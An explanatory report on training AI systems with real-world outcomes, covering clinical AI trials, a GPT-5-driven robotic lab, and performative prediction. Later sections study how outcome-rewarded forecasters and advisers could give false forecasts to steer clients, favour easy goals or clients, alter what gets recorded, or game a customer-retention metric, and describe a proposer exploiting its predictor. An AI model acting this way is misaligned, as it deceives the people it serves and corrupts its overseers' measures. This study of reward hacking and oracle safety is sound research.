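In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at 15 clinics access to AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians graded 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. However, they graded the written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some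 of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and selected the graders.

When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference, about 40 patients, was not statistically significant, and Penda failed to reach patients from 12,670 visits in the AI group alone. Under the sample-size rule of thumb, detecting a difference this small would take about 25,000 answered calls per group, more than three times as many as Penda had.

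A second trial followed patients much more closely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and lost track of only about 1% of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

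The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

Clinicians' work again improved more clearly than patients' health. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan 71% higher. But the trial detected no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. This may be partly because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. In 1,000 cases with red alerts, they followed it fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%, although experts rated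 about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate.

The systems trained on outcomes are therefore different from the one tested on patients:

| System | Trained on patient outcomes? | Tested in patients' care? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Yes, survival | No, records only |
| Model by Xiao and colleagues | Yes, readmission and death | No, records only |
| HCC-STAR | Partly, survival for its forecasts | No, records only |
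| AI Consult | No | Yes, two studies |

### What a trial would give a trainer

A randomised trial would remove the confounding that undermines training on records, but it would provide very little training signal. The second Penda trial recorded 196 treatment failures and produced one estimate of the whole tool's effect. That estimate can't show which of the tool's thousands of comments helped.

To estimate the effect of each kind of warning, a trainer would have to show or withhold individual alerts at random. Penda already has much of the necessary software. In the first study, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access and logged the alerts they would have seen. Each kind of warning would need its own large sample, though, and withholding a warning about a serious danger raises ethical questions.

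Deaths and hospital admissions occurred in 0.4% of patients without AI and 0.3% with it. Under the rule of thumb, detecting a real drop of that size would require about 56,000 patients per group. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years, and by then newer models would probably have replaced the one under test.

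Sepsis would be an easier place to start because deaths are more common, so a trial would need fewer patients. If the AI Clinician really reduced mortality from 16% to 8%, a trial with about 260 patients per group could probably detect it. Detecting a drop to 14% would take about 5,100 per group.

Expert grades are a much faster signal than patient outcomes. At Penda, 2,000 graded visits were enough to show a clear improvement, and a trainer could reward a model for good grades within days. But the grades record experts' judgements of the care, not what happened to the patients, and neither Penda study showed that the better-graded care made patients healthier.

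## Can laboratory results train AI systems that do science?

A laboratory can produce outcomes much faster than a hospital, and it can repeat a test under nearly the same conditions. A robot can mix a reaction one afternoon and measure the yield the next day. A system can use that result without changing its language model, either by showing the result to the model before the next proposal or by refitting a separate statistical model. It can also use the result to update the language model's weights, but few published systems do this with results from a physical laboratory.

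### Where the result goes

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that the laboratory returned measurements after each round, which GPT-5 used to design the next experiments. GPT-5's weights stayed the same, so what it learned lasted only as long as the results were in its prompt. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent for laboratory robots that also accumulates experience without training.

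Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a materials project that retrains a separate model. When researchers make a predicted crystal, it goes into the database used to train the prediction programs.

Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers, does change a language model's weights. It trained its Neon model on data from its own laboratory, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Neon has about a trillion weights and beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark, but it interprets X-ray measurements of materials rather than choosing which material to make. In a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, one of the company's investors describes a larger ambition, in which "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment".

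Reinforcement learning can also use written procedures. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) trains a model called QFANG to write instructions for making organic compounds, and rewards each step that matches the recorded one. A different procedure that worked just as well would therefore score lower.

### One loop, from design to update

GPT-5's task at Ginkgo was to make a protein more cheaply using cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of DNA, extract from broken-up cells, and chemicals such as salts and sugars. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure a mixture's brightness to determine how much protein it has made.

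GPT-5 designed experiments for one plate of 384 tiny wells at a time. A full plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each and used other wells for reference samples. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, so the researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed. The robots then filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours at 30°C, and measured the glow.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
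|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the chemicals GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis tools, the paper that held the record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

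These rounds took six months and used 480 plates. Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, as does OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

The early measurements were very noisy. In some plates, wells with the same mixture varied by more than 40% of their average. Staff changed several solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. The average of four wells then has a typical error of about 8.5%. Among thousands of mixtures, errors of that size can still affect which one scores highest, so the researchers retested the leading ones in larger containers.

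Those tests also showed that yields in the small wells imperfectly predicted yields in other containers, even though every reaction had the same volume. Two of the best mixtures each made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in test tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture, but 0.29 and 0.72 grams per litre in the small wells.

An experiment can fail even when the idea behind it is good. In one plate, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error that left every well with only glucose and ribose, which can't make protein. Training that rewarded yield would have penalised all the reasoning behind that plate, even if only the arithmetic was wrong. Smith and colleagues found only one other faulty design among the 480 plates, and added a check to stop that error from recurring. From the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 records of dispensing errors and actual incubation times, which can help distinguish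 a bad mixture from a bad measurement.

The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The comparison is imperfect because the older figure comes from another team's paper, not from a test at Ginkgo. The gain may also be limited to some proteins. When the researchers used one of the leading mixtures to make 12 others, they could detect only nine.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from feedback, because performance jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers changed the ingredients, tools and information all at once. They also had no comparison group in which GPT-5 designed as many plates without seeing the results.

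### Testing the feedback itself

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison in simulated science problems. A language model proposes equations that might describe a system, such as an equation for how quickly an enzyme works. A numerical program fits each equation to the results, calculates how strongly the data support it, and chooses the next experiment.

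The program chooses the experiment expected to be most informative, which may not be the one with the best result. Suppose a drug slows an enzyme either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Adding a large amount of that molecule distinguishes the two explanations, because they predict different reaction rates. A reward for high yield would reinforce such a test only if the knowledge led to higher yields later.

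Yuh and colleagues varied the feedback the language model received from the numerical program. One version received both the support for each equation and the errors in its predictions, two received only one of these, and the fourth received neither. On both sets of problems, final error was lowest with full feedback and highest with none. All four versions still used the results to refit the equations and choose experiments, so the test measures only the value of the extra feedback.

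Refitting the equations mattered a great deal. In a separate test, the language model had 20 observations and 12 candidate equations, including the correct one. Prediction error was about a fifth as large when the numerical program chose and fitted the equation as when the language model predicted directly from the data. When there are few measurements, using them to fit equations may be better than using them to change billions of weights.

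These comparisons are affordable because the experiments are simulated. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) used simulated biology for the same reason in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*. The language models tested often proposed mechanisms that fitted the data they had collected but failed under new starting conditions. A reward for fitting past results would not penalize this weakness.

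### Predicting results to save experiments

Updating a language model through reinforcement learning takes many more results than refitting an equation. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of training a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. With 100 updates, 32 situations per update and eight proposals per situation, training requires 25,600 results. If each result takes 45 hours on an advanced chip, the total is 1,152,000 chip-hours, which would cost over $16 million.

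Ginkgo's laboratory tested a similar number of mixtures, and Smith and colleagues consider that enough for reinforcement learning. But GPT-5 designed each plate as a whole. If each design received one reward, the 480 plates would provide only 480 rewards, all for making the same protein.

When only a few experiments have been run, another language model can predict the results of the rest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using records of 2,653 machine-learning experiments that had taken 171,862 chip-hours to run. They measured how well the predicted ranking of new experiments matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Adding past results from the same kind of experiment to the prompt raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other kinds of experiment helped less, raising it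 from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate set of tests.

Without past results, models' predictions are useful but unreliable. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and analysed 269 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best predictor. Its predictions explained 49% of the variation in the results and got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time. It tended to underestimate large effects, predicting only about 60% of their size. The researchers asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research, where every proposal is meant to improve something.

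Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with rewards based on predicted gains. They gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments and had it predict the gain from each of Qwen's proposals. Proposals with higher predicted gains earned more reward, with a bonus for variety and penalties for repeats and for proposals that couldn't run. During training, they also ran 100 of the proposals and used the results to correct GPT-6 Sol's predictions.

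They then tested the proposals in real training runs on tasks they had held back. The table gives the results for standard language models, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Share that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
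| Qwen, trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained Qwen did better than GPT-6 Sol given past results in only 51.7% of the test situations, so its higher average came from larger gains rather than more frequent ones. Still, training with 200 real experiments much improved Qwen's average proposal, while using real results for every reward would have required thousands of experiments.

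### When the proposer exploits the predictor

Without corrections, the predictor became less accurate than guessing. It picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training, but only 37% of the time after 128 updates. Its records had not changed, but training had pushed Qwen towards ideas that the predictor overrated, so a high predicted gain had become a sign of a bad proposal.

One such idea was a change to the training algorithm for a small model called NanoChat. The predictor forecast a clear improvement, but the change made the model worse. By update 64, this idea's share of Qwen's NanoChat proposals had risen from 30% to 79%. In the version with corrections, the researchers tested the change early and added the bad result to the predictor's records. The idea's share then fell to 8%.

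The corrections worked because Lin and colleagues tested the proposals that the predictor rated highest, which were the ones training was about to reinforce. After 128 updates and one more round of corrections, the predictor still picked the better proposal 61% of the time. When the researchers used the same number of runs to test a random sample of Qwen's proposals, the average gain was 10.8 instead of 17.1.

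A chemistry or biology laboratory could do the same at little extra cost, since it would want to test the most promising proposals anyway. It would have to record failures as carefully as successes.

### The failures that nobody published

Published experiments pair each method with a result, so they could serve as training data. The main problems are that the model may already have read the results (leakage) and that journals mostly report successes. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* quotes Liam Fedus, a co-founder of Periodic Labs, as saying that negative results are "seldom published".

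Suppose chemists try one recipe 100 times and it works 80 times. They try a more fashionable recipe 1,000 times and it works 200 times. If they publish every success and one failure in 20, the archive looks like this:

| | Real success rate | Published successes | Published failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 80% | 80 | 1 | 99% |
| Fashionable recipe | 20% | 200 | 40 | 83% |

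A predictor trained with a proper scoring rule would learn the rates in the last column. A model trained to imitate published successes would do worse still, because it would favour the fashionable recipe. If the trainer knew that only one failure in 20 was published, they could recover the real rates by counting each published failure 20 times. But in practice the share of failures that is published is unknown, and it probably differs between fields and between recipes.

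According to 机器之心, Fedus told an interviewer that two groups can get different results from the same experiment, and that papers often leave out crucial details. Periodic Labs therefore records the hypothesis, method and result of each of its own experiments, including failures. It tried having scientists wear cameras, but they disliked it, so they now make voice notes and upload their laboratory notebooks.

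Owning a laboratory doesn't completely remove selection from the training data. The materials project adds only successfully made crystals to its database, so it retrains its programs without data on its failures. Even a laboratory that records every result has data only on the experiments it chose to run.

### More proposals than tests

When a model generates the proposals, that choice excludes almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). The laboratory tested 211 of them, or about one in 1,500, and 17 met the target for binding to another protein.

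Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate as soon as a model produces it. Each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so proposing candidates faster may only lengthen the queue for testing.

The outcomes that matter most in medicine take far longer to observe than the result of an overnight lab experiment. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine began a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, a model rewarded for the approval would receive a single yes-or-no signal in 2029 or 2030.

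## When does an outcome reward teach a model to influence events?

People may read a forecast and act on it, so a forecast can affect outcomes that depend on people, unlike the yield of a chemical reaction. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it describes is called a performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes such effects as common whenever predictions concern people. Sometimes the effect is the purpose of the prediction, as when a warning about an illness helps to prevent it. It becomes a problem for training when a model can earn more reward by changing the event than by predicting it accurately.

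### Why the best-scoring forecast can be false

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use a function f to describe how a forecast affects an event's probability. If the model forecasts p, the event then has probability f(p). A forecast counts as honest if it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, which means that f(p) = p and p is a fixed point of f.

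Suppose a website publishes a model's forecast of whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and a high forecast attracts backers. The campaign has a 35% chance of success after a forecast of 0% and a 75% chance after a forecast of 100%, with a straight line in between:

f(p) = 0.35 + 0.4p

The only honest forecast is 58.3%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

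The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second measures the event's uncertainty, which is greatest when its probability is 50%. Here the forecast affects both terms, whereas ordinarily it affects only the first.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.2500 |
| 58.3% | 58.3% | 0 | 0.2431 | 0.2431 |
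| 75% | 65% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 90% | 71% | 0.0361 | 0.2059 | 0.2420 |

Raising the forecast slightly above 58.3% barely reduces accuracy, because the square of a small error is tiny. But even a small increase makes success more likely and the event easier to predict. The two effects balance at 75%, so the model gets its best score from a forecast that is 10 points too high.

For the Brier score, the gap at the balance point equals the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here that is 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. The gap disappears only in the special cases where the forecast has no influence or is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier and log scores, fails in some situations like this. They also show that if f were drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast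 would almost never be honest.

When there are only two possible outcomes, a trainer who knows a limit on the model's influence can design a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to the truth as desired. In the crowdfunding case, a rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use can lower the best forecast to 60%, when the true probability is 59%. But under that rule, a small error near 67% is penalized almost 800 times as much as the same error near 50%, so a model would learn little about accuracy at the lower end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees forecasts this close to the truth has a similar imbalance.

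With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error, meaning the gap between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. In 948 random simulations with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best forecast under the Brier score and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

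Sometimes several different forecasts would each be honest, because publishing any one of them makes it accurate. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula for how readers react, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes a run exactly that likely. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, where lower is better. The best score, 0.054, comes from a forecast of 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. A model that fully optimised its score would therefore forecast 100%, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and the bank would probably have survived.

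There may also be no honest forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified case based on Covid-19. If the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, the authorities take measures that prevent it. Otherwise they do nothing and the surge happens. A forecast of 50% then gets the best possible Brier score, 0.25, even though the surge is certain to follow.

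### What an adviser gains by steering its client

A model rewarded for accuracy can also gain by steering someone's decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to the wholesaler. A sales manager asks the model how likely a restaurant is to stay if it gets a discount, and how likely if it gets free delivery. The manager then picks the option with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% with the discount and 25% with free delivery.

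If the model reports both honestly, the manager offers the discount and the model's expected log score is −0.69. If the model claims the discount has only a 20% chance of working, the manager offers free delivery, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because a 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. The false claim doesn't lower the model's score, because nobody sees what the discount would have done. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one forecaster advises a client who always takes the option with the best forecast.

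Hudson also trained a small neural network to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. Each training update accounted for how the network's forecast would change the decision. The network became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Its accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

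An alternative is to reward the adviser when the client succeeds, but the adviser may then recommend easy goals. Suppose it helps restaurants set sales targets and earns a point for each target met. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of raising sales by 2%, and an ambitious one has a 40% chance of raising them by 10%. If a failed plan changes nothing, then on average the ambitious plan raises sales by 4% and the cautious one by 1.8%, but the cautious plan earns more than twice the reward.

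The adviser can also get more reward by having clients who were already likely to succeed. Advice might raise one restaurant's chance of success from 80% to 82% and another's from 20% to 50%. The second restaurant benefits 15 times as much, but the first gives the adviser a higher expected reward. If the way the adviser answers affects who keeps using it, training can favour answers that discourage struggling clients from coming back.

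Finally, the adviser may affect what gets recorded. It could remind only the clients who are doing well to report their results, or persuade a failing client to call the project a trial that doesn't count. The recorded success rate would rise even though no client had done better.

### When influence is the job

An actor is supposed to cause the outcome. If it keeps a restaurant as a customer by making deliveries more reliable, its trainers get what they wanted. But it could also keep the restaurant by hiding a cancellation fee in the contract, or change only the measurement by ordering one crate in the restaurant's name on day 89. All three earn the same reward if the records show an active customer on day 90.

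Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe the general problem as a performance measure that specifies the ends but not the means. They consider it impractical to assign a value to every possible means in a real setting. Trainers can treat any attempt by a pure forecaster to influence events as a fault, but for an actor they have to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable, and the outcome alone doesn't contain the information to do that.

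### What training has to include

Training directly rewards influence only if the model's outputs affect outcomes, those outcomes determine its reward, and the model tries enough different outputs for the effect to change its scores. FutureWorld's models learn from each day's outcomes, but this doesn't reward influence when their forecasts don't affect the outcome, as with the temperature in Dallas. A published forecast may move a market, but the model learns nothing from this if nobody uses the result for training.

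Finding the effect by trial and error can also take a lot of data. In the crowdfunding case, the best forecast improves the expected score by only 0.0056 over the honest one. By the sample-size rule of thumb, detecting that difference would take about 16,000 published forecasts of each kind. Training can pick up weaker signals than that, but a model that rarely makes influential forecasts is unlikely to find the benefit.

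The update method also matters. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson compare two ways of training a forecaster whose forecasts affect events. One updates the forecaster based on how its score would have changed if the forecast had moved but the outcome had stayed the same. Under suitable conditions, repeating these updates leads to an honest forecast, which is 58.3% in the crowdfunding case. The other, policy gradients, reinforces forecasts that earned good scores. Those scores include the forecast's effect on the event, so training pushes the model towards 75%.

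GRPO, the policy-gradient method used to train most of the forecasters described earlier, may or may not teach a model to influence events, depending on which outcomes it compares. Suppose the model produces forecasts of 55% and 65%. The website could publish each forecast for a different but similar campaign, or the trainer could score both on a single campaign for which the website published 60%.

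| Forecast | Expected Brier score, each published for its own campaign | Expected Brier score, both scored on one campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2455 | 0.2435 |
| 65% | 0.2395 | 0.2455 |

If each forecast has its own campaign, training favours 65%, because the higher forecast makes its own campaign more predictable. If both forecasts share one campaign, the true probability is 59%, so training favours 55%, which is closer. Scoring a whole group of rollouts on one outcome, as forecasting systems normally do, therefore removes most of the direct reward for influence. This doesn't work for a model that gives advice or takes actions, because each recommendation or action needs its own outcome.

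### Can archived training still lead to influence?

A model trained on past events can't change them, so it can't increase its reward by influencing outcomes, however much it explores. The concern is what the model does later, when people start to act on its forecasts.

In an Alignment Forum essay on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue that training on archived data doesn't determine how a model will behave later. A model that reports its honest estimate and one that reports whatever it expects to score best give identical answers to every archived question, so training can't favour either. On the crowdfunding website, however, the honest model would forecast 58.3% and the score-maximising one 75%.

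A model might also learn to make its earlier forecasts come true whenever it gets the chance. Training on archived events can't reveal or discourage this tendency, because the model can't influence events that have already happened. This limitation matters more if developers later give the forecaster tools, such as the ability to send messages.

The essay also replies that both models have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximising one must also work out which forecast would score best. On archived questions scored with a proper rule, that extra step never changes the answer, so training does not favour learning it. This is a plausible argument that honest reporting is simpler to learn, but it is weaker for a language model that has already learned to pursue goals in other training, since such a model may have little more to learn to maximise a score.

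Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a more formal version of the reply. They propose training a predictor on fixed data and never rewarding or selecting it for what happens after people use its predictions. When someone uses the predictor, a separate check asks it how likely an answer is to cause harm and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. To cause the kinds of harm the paper considers, the predictor would have to underestimate danger very badly or in a consistent way across many questions. The paper argues that few possible predictors do this, and that training on fixed data gives no signal for finding them. Its main theorem is

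probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those two numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R should be small but do not measure them in a trained model, and for part of the data preparation they only list requirements. One objection is that a network could develop goals of its own during training, even though nothing rewarded them. They answer that such a network would still need the same rare pattern of coordinated errors to cause harm, so their bound covers it. They accept that their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse,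 or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

They also agree that training a model on outcomes from after its deployment would create pressure to influence events. Such training includes choosing between saved versions of the model by how accurate each proved in use. The argument therefore supports training on archived outcomes, but not live training on events that the forecasts can affect.

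Bengio and colleagues allow later outcomes to enter the fixed dataset for a new training run. That dataset then includes events that an earlier model influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they fit the next model to the changed data.

In the crowdfunding case, the cycle leads to an honest forecast. If the first model forecasts 50%, then 55% of campaigns succeed, so the next model forecasts 55%. The one after that forecasts 57%, and the forecasts settle at 58.3%. In the bank example, the final forecast depends on the first one. Starting at 50% leads eventually to 10%, but starting at 70% leads to 90%. The first forecast can therefore determine whether the bank survives, even though no model in the cycle gains anything by influencing depositors.

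### Incentives that training can uncover

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and learning to act on it. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the model's performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not teach the behaviour even to a capable model with plenty of experience. A seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal the incentive.

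To test this, researchers had a program repeatedly predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. With ordinary gradient descent, the program learned to predict zero and didn't exploit this effect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make one bad prediction to get easier questions later. Success was still measured by accuracy, but copies that had made their later predictions easier were more likely to survive.

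A second test used a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The discount factor was zero, so only the immediate reward counted and the program should never have cooperated. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs, without any population. A program that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so the current action appears to cause a reward that the previous one produced. Because of this confounding, setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that a program will learn to maximize only its immediate reward.

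Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles people will click. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who saw little they liked used the site less. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted more quickly. The extra change appeared only in systems with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that the problem may not appear in weak models. The researchers built readers' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real readers would respond.

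Companies that select models by live results run a similar outer loop. Meta's seven-day tests of its social chatbot, for example, could favour a version that changes users' habits, even if that version's own training never rewarded doing so. But Meta chose among a few versions, which is a much weaker search than repeatedly copying the best of a large population.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment on whether a language model trained as a forecaster learns to influence the events it forecasts. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study learned to change what simulated users did, but they talked to those users directly and received ratings within a few turns. A forecaster's influence usually passes through many readers and may take months to appear, so a model would take longer to discover it by trial and error. Researchers could test for this kind of learning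 with a simulated public that reads the forecasts and responds according to a known formula. With the formula from the crowdfunding case, a model whose forecasts rose from 58% towards 75% during training would be learning to influence the result.

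## How can training remove the incentive to influence outcomes?

A forecaster on the crowdfunding website gains by publishing 75% instead of the honest 58.3% only because backers read the forecast, their reaction changes the campaign's chance of success, and the result determines the reward. Trainers can remove this incentive by preventing any one of these steps, but every known way of doing so also discards something the model could have learned from.

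### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small random share of a model's answers. When an answer is hidden, an automated program waits for the outcome and scores it. When people see the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens:

reward = H × S(forecast, outcome)

Training can remove the incentive to influence outcomes by hiding some forecasts and rewarding the model only for those, using a proper scoring rule. A hidden forecast can't change the event, so the model scores best by reporting how likely the event is if nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this design a counterfactual oracle.

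The drawback of this guarantee is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Suppose a campaign has a 50% chance of success if the website publishes no forecast. The model answers 50%, and publishing that answer raises the chance to 55%. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same effect when they trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

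Hiding only a small share of answers also yields few labels, because the model can learn only from the hidden forecasts. If the website hides 1% of 10,000 forecasts, the model can learn from only 100 outcomes. At FutureWorld's rate of 500 questions a day, hiding 1% would yield five labels a day, and collecting the 5,120 used to train the model in *Future-as-Label* would take almost three years. Hiding half the answers would provide enough labels, but users would not see half the forecasts they asked for.

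The hidden cases may also differ from the rest. Random selection makes them similar on average, but a hospital is unlikely to agree to hide a forecast about a patient in danger. If it hides only routine forecasts, the model gets no training on emergencies. People may also act differently when they get no answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a model is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its hidden answer can be scored only if doctors try the treatment anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second model when the first model's answer is hidden, because the first model would then have to predict the effect of the second one's answer. It is hard to stop people from asking a second model when several are public.

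*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that doesn't require hiding real answers. The system chooses its answer using an internal model of a world where nobody reads it. The answer is only as good as that model, and there are no hidden cases to check it against.

Archived training gets the same protection for free, but neither method tests what the model does when people are reading.

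### Fining the forecaster for inaccuracy

Another approach is to publish every forecast and change how it is scored. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to a proper scoring rule. The further a forecast is from the truth, the more likely it is to fail the audit and incur a fine.

Chan proves that no fine, however large, makes the honest forecast the best one, except when the honest forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%. A tiny exaggeration hardly changes the chance of failing the audit, but it does make the event slightly easier to predict. The crowdfunding case fits one of Chan's formulas. If the chance of failing the audit is the square of the error, the best forecast is

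h + α(2h − 1) / (2 − 4α + 2c)

where h is the honest forecast (58.3%), α is the strength of the forecast's influence (0.4) and c is the fine. With no fine, this gives 75%. A fine of 1, which is as large as the worst possible Brier penalty, lowers it to 61.1%, and a fine of 10 lowers it to 58.7%. In practice, that may be close enough.

Chan gets exact honesty by paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens, so that only the audit affects its reward. A model trained this way would learn from the auditor and not from outcomes, and the auditor would have to know how far each forecast is from the truth. An auditor who knew that would have little need for a forecaster. Chan acknowledges this problem and adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The second problem seems easier, because a trainer could subtract the fine from the reward.

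### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the gain from steering a client by having two models forecast the same options and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. If one of them steers the client towards an option that is easier to predict, both scores rise and the difference stays the same.

In the earlier example, a restaurant has a 50% chance of staying if the sales manager offers a discount and a 25% chance with free delivery. A lone forecaster gained by claiming that the discount had only a 20% chance of working. Now suppose there are two forecasters, and the manager uses the higher forecast for each option. If both make the false claim, the manager chooses free delivery and each gets a reward of zero. Either could do better by telling the truth about the discount. The manager would then offer the discount, and the expected log scores would be −0.69 for the honest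 forecaster and −0.92 for the other. The honest forecaster would gain 0.22 and its rival would lose the same amount.

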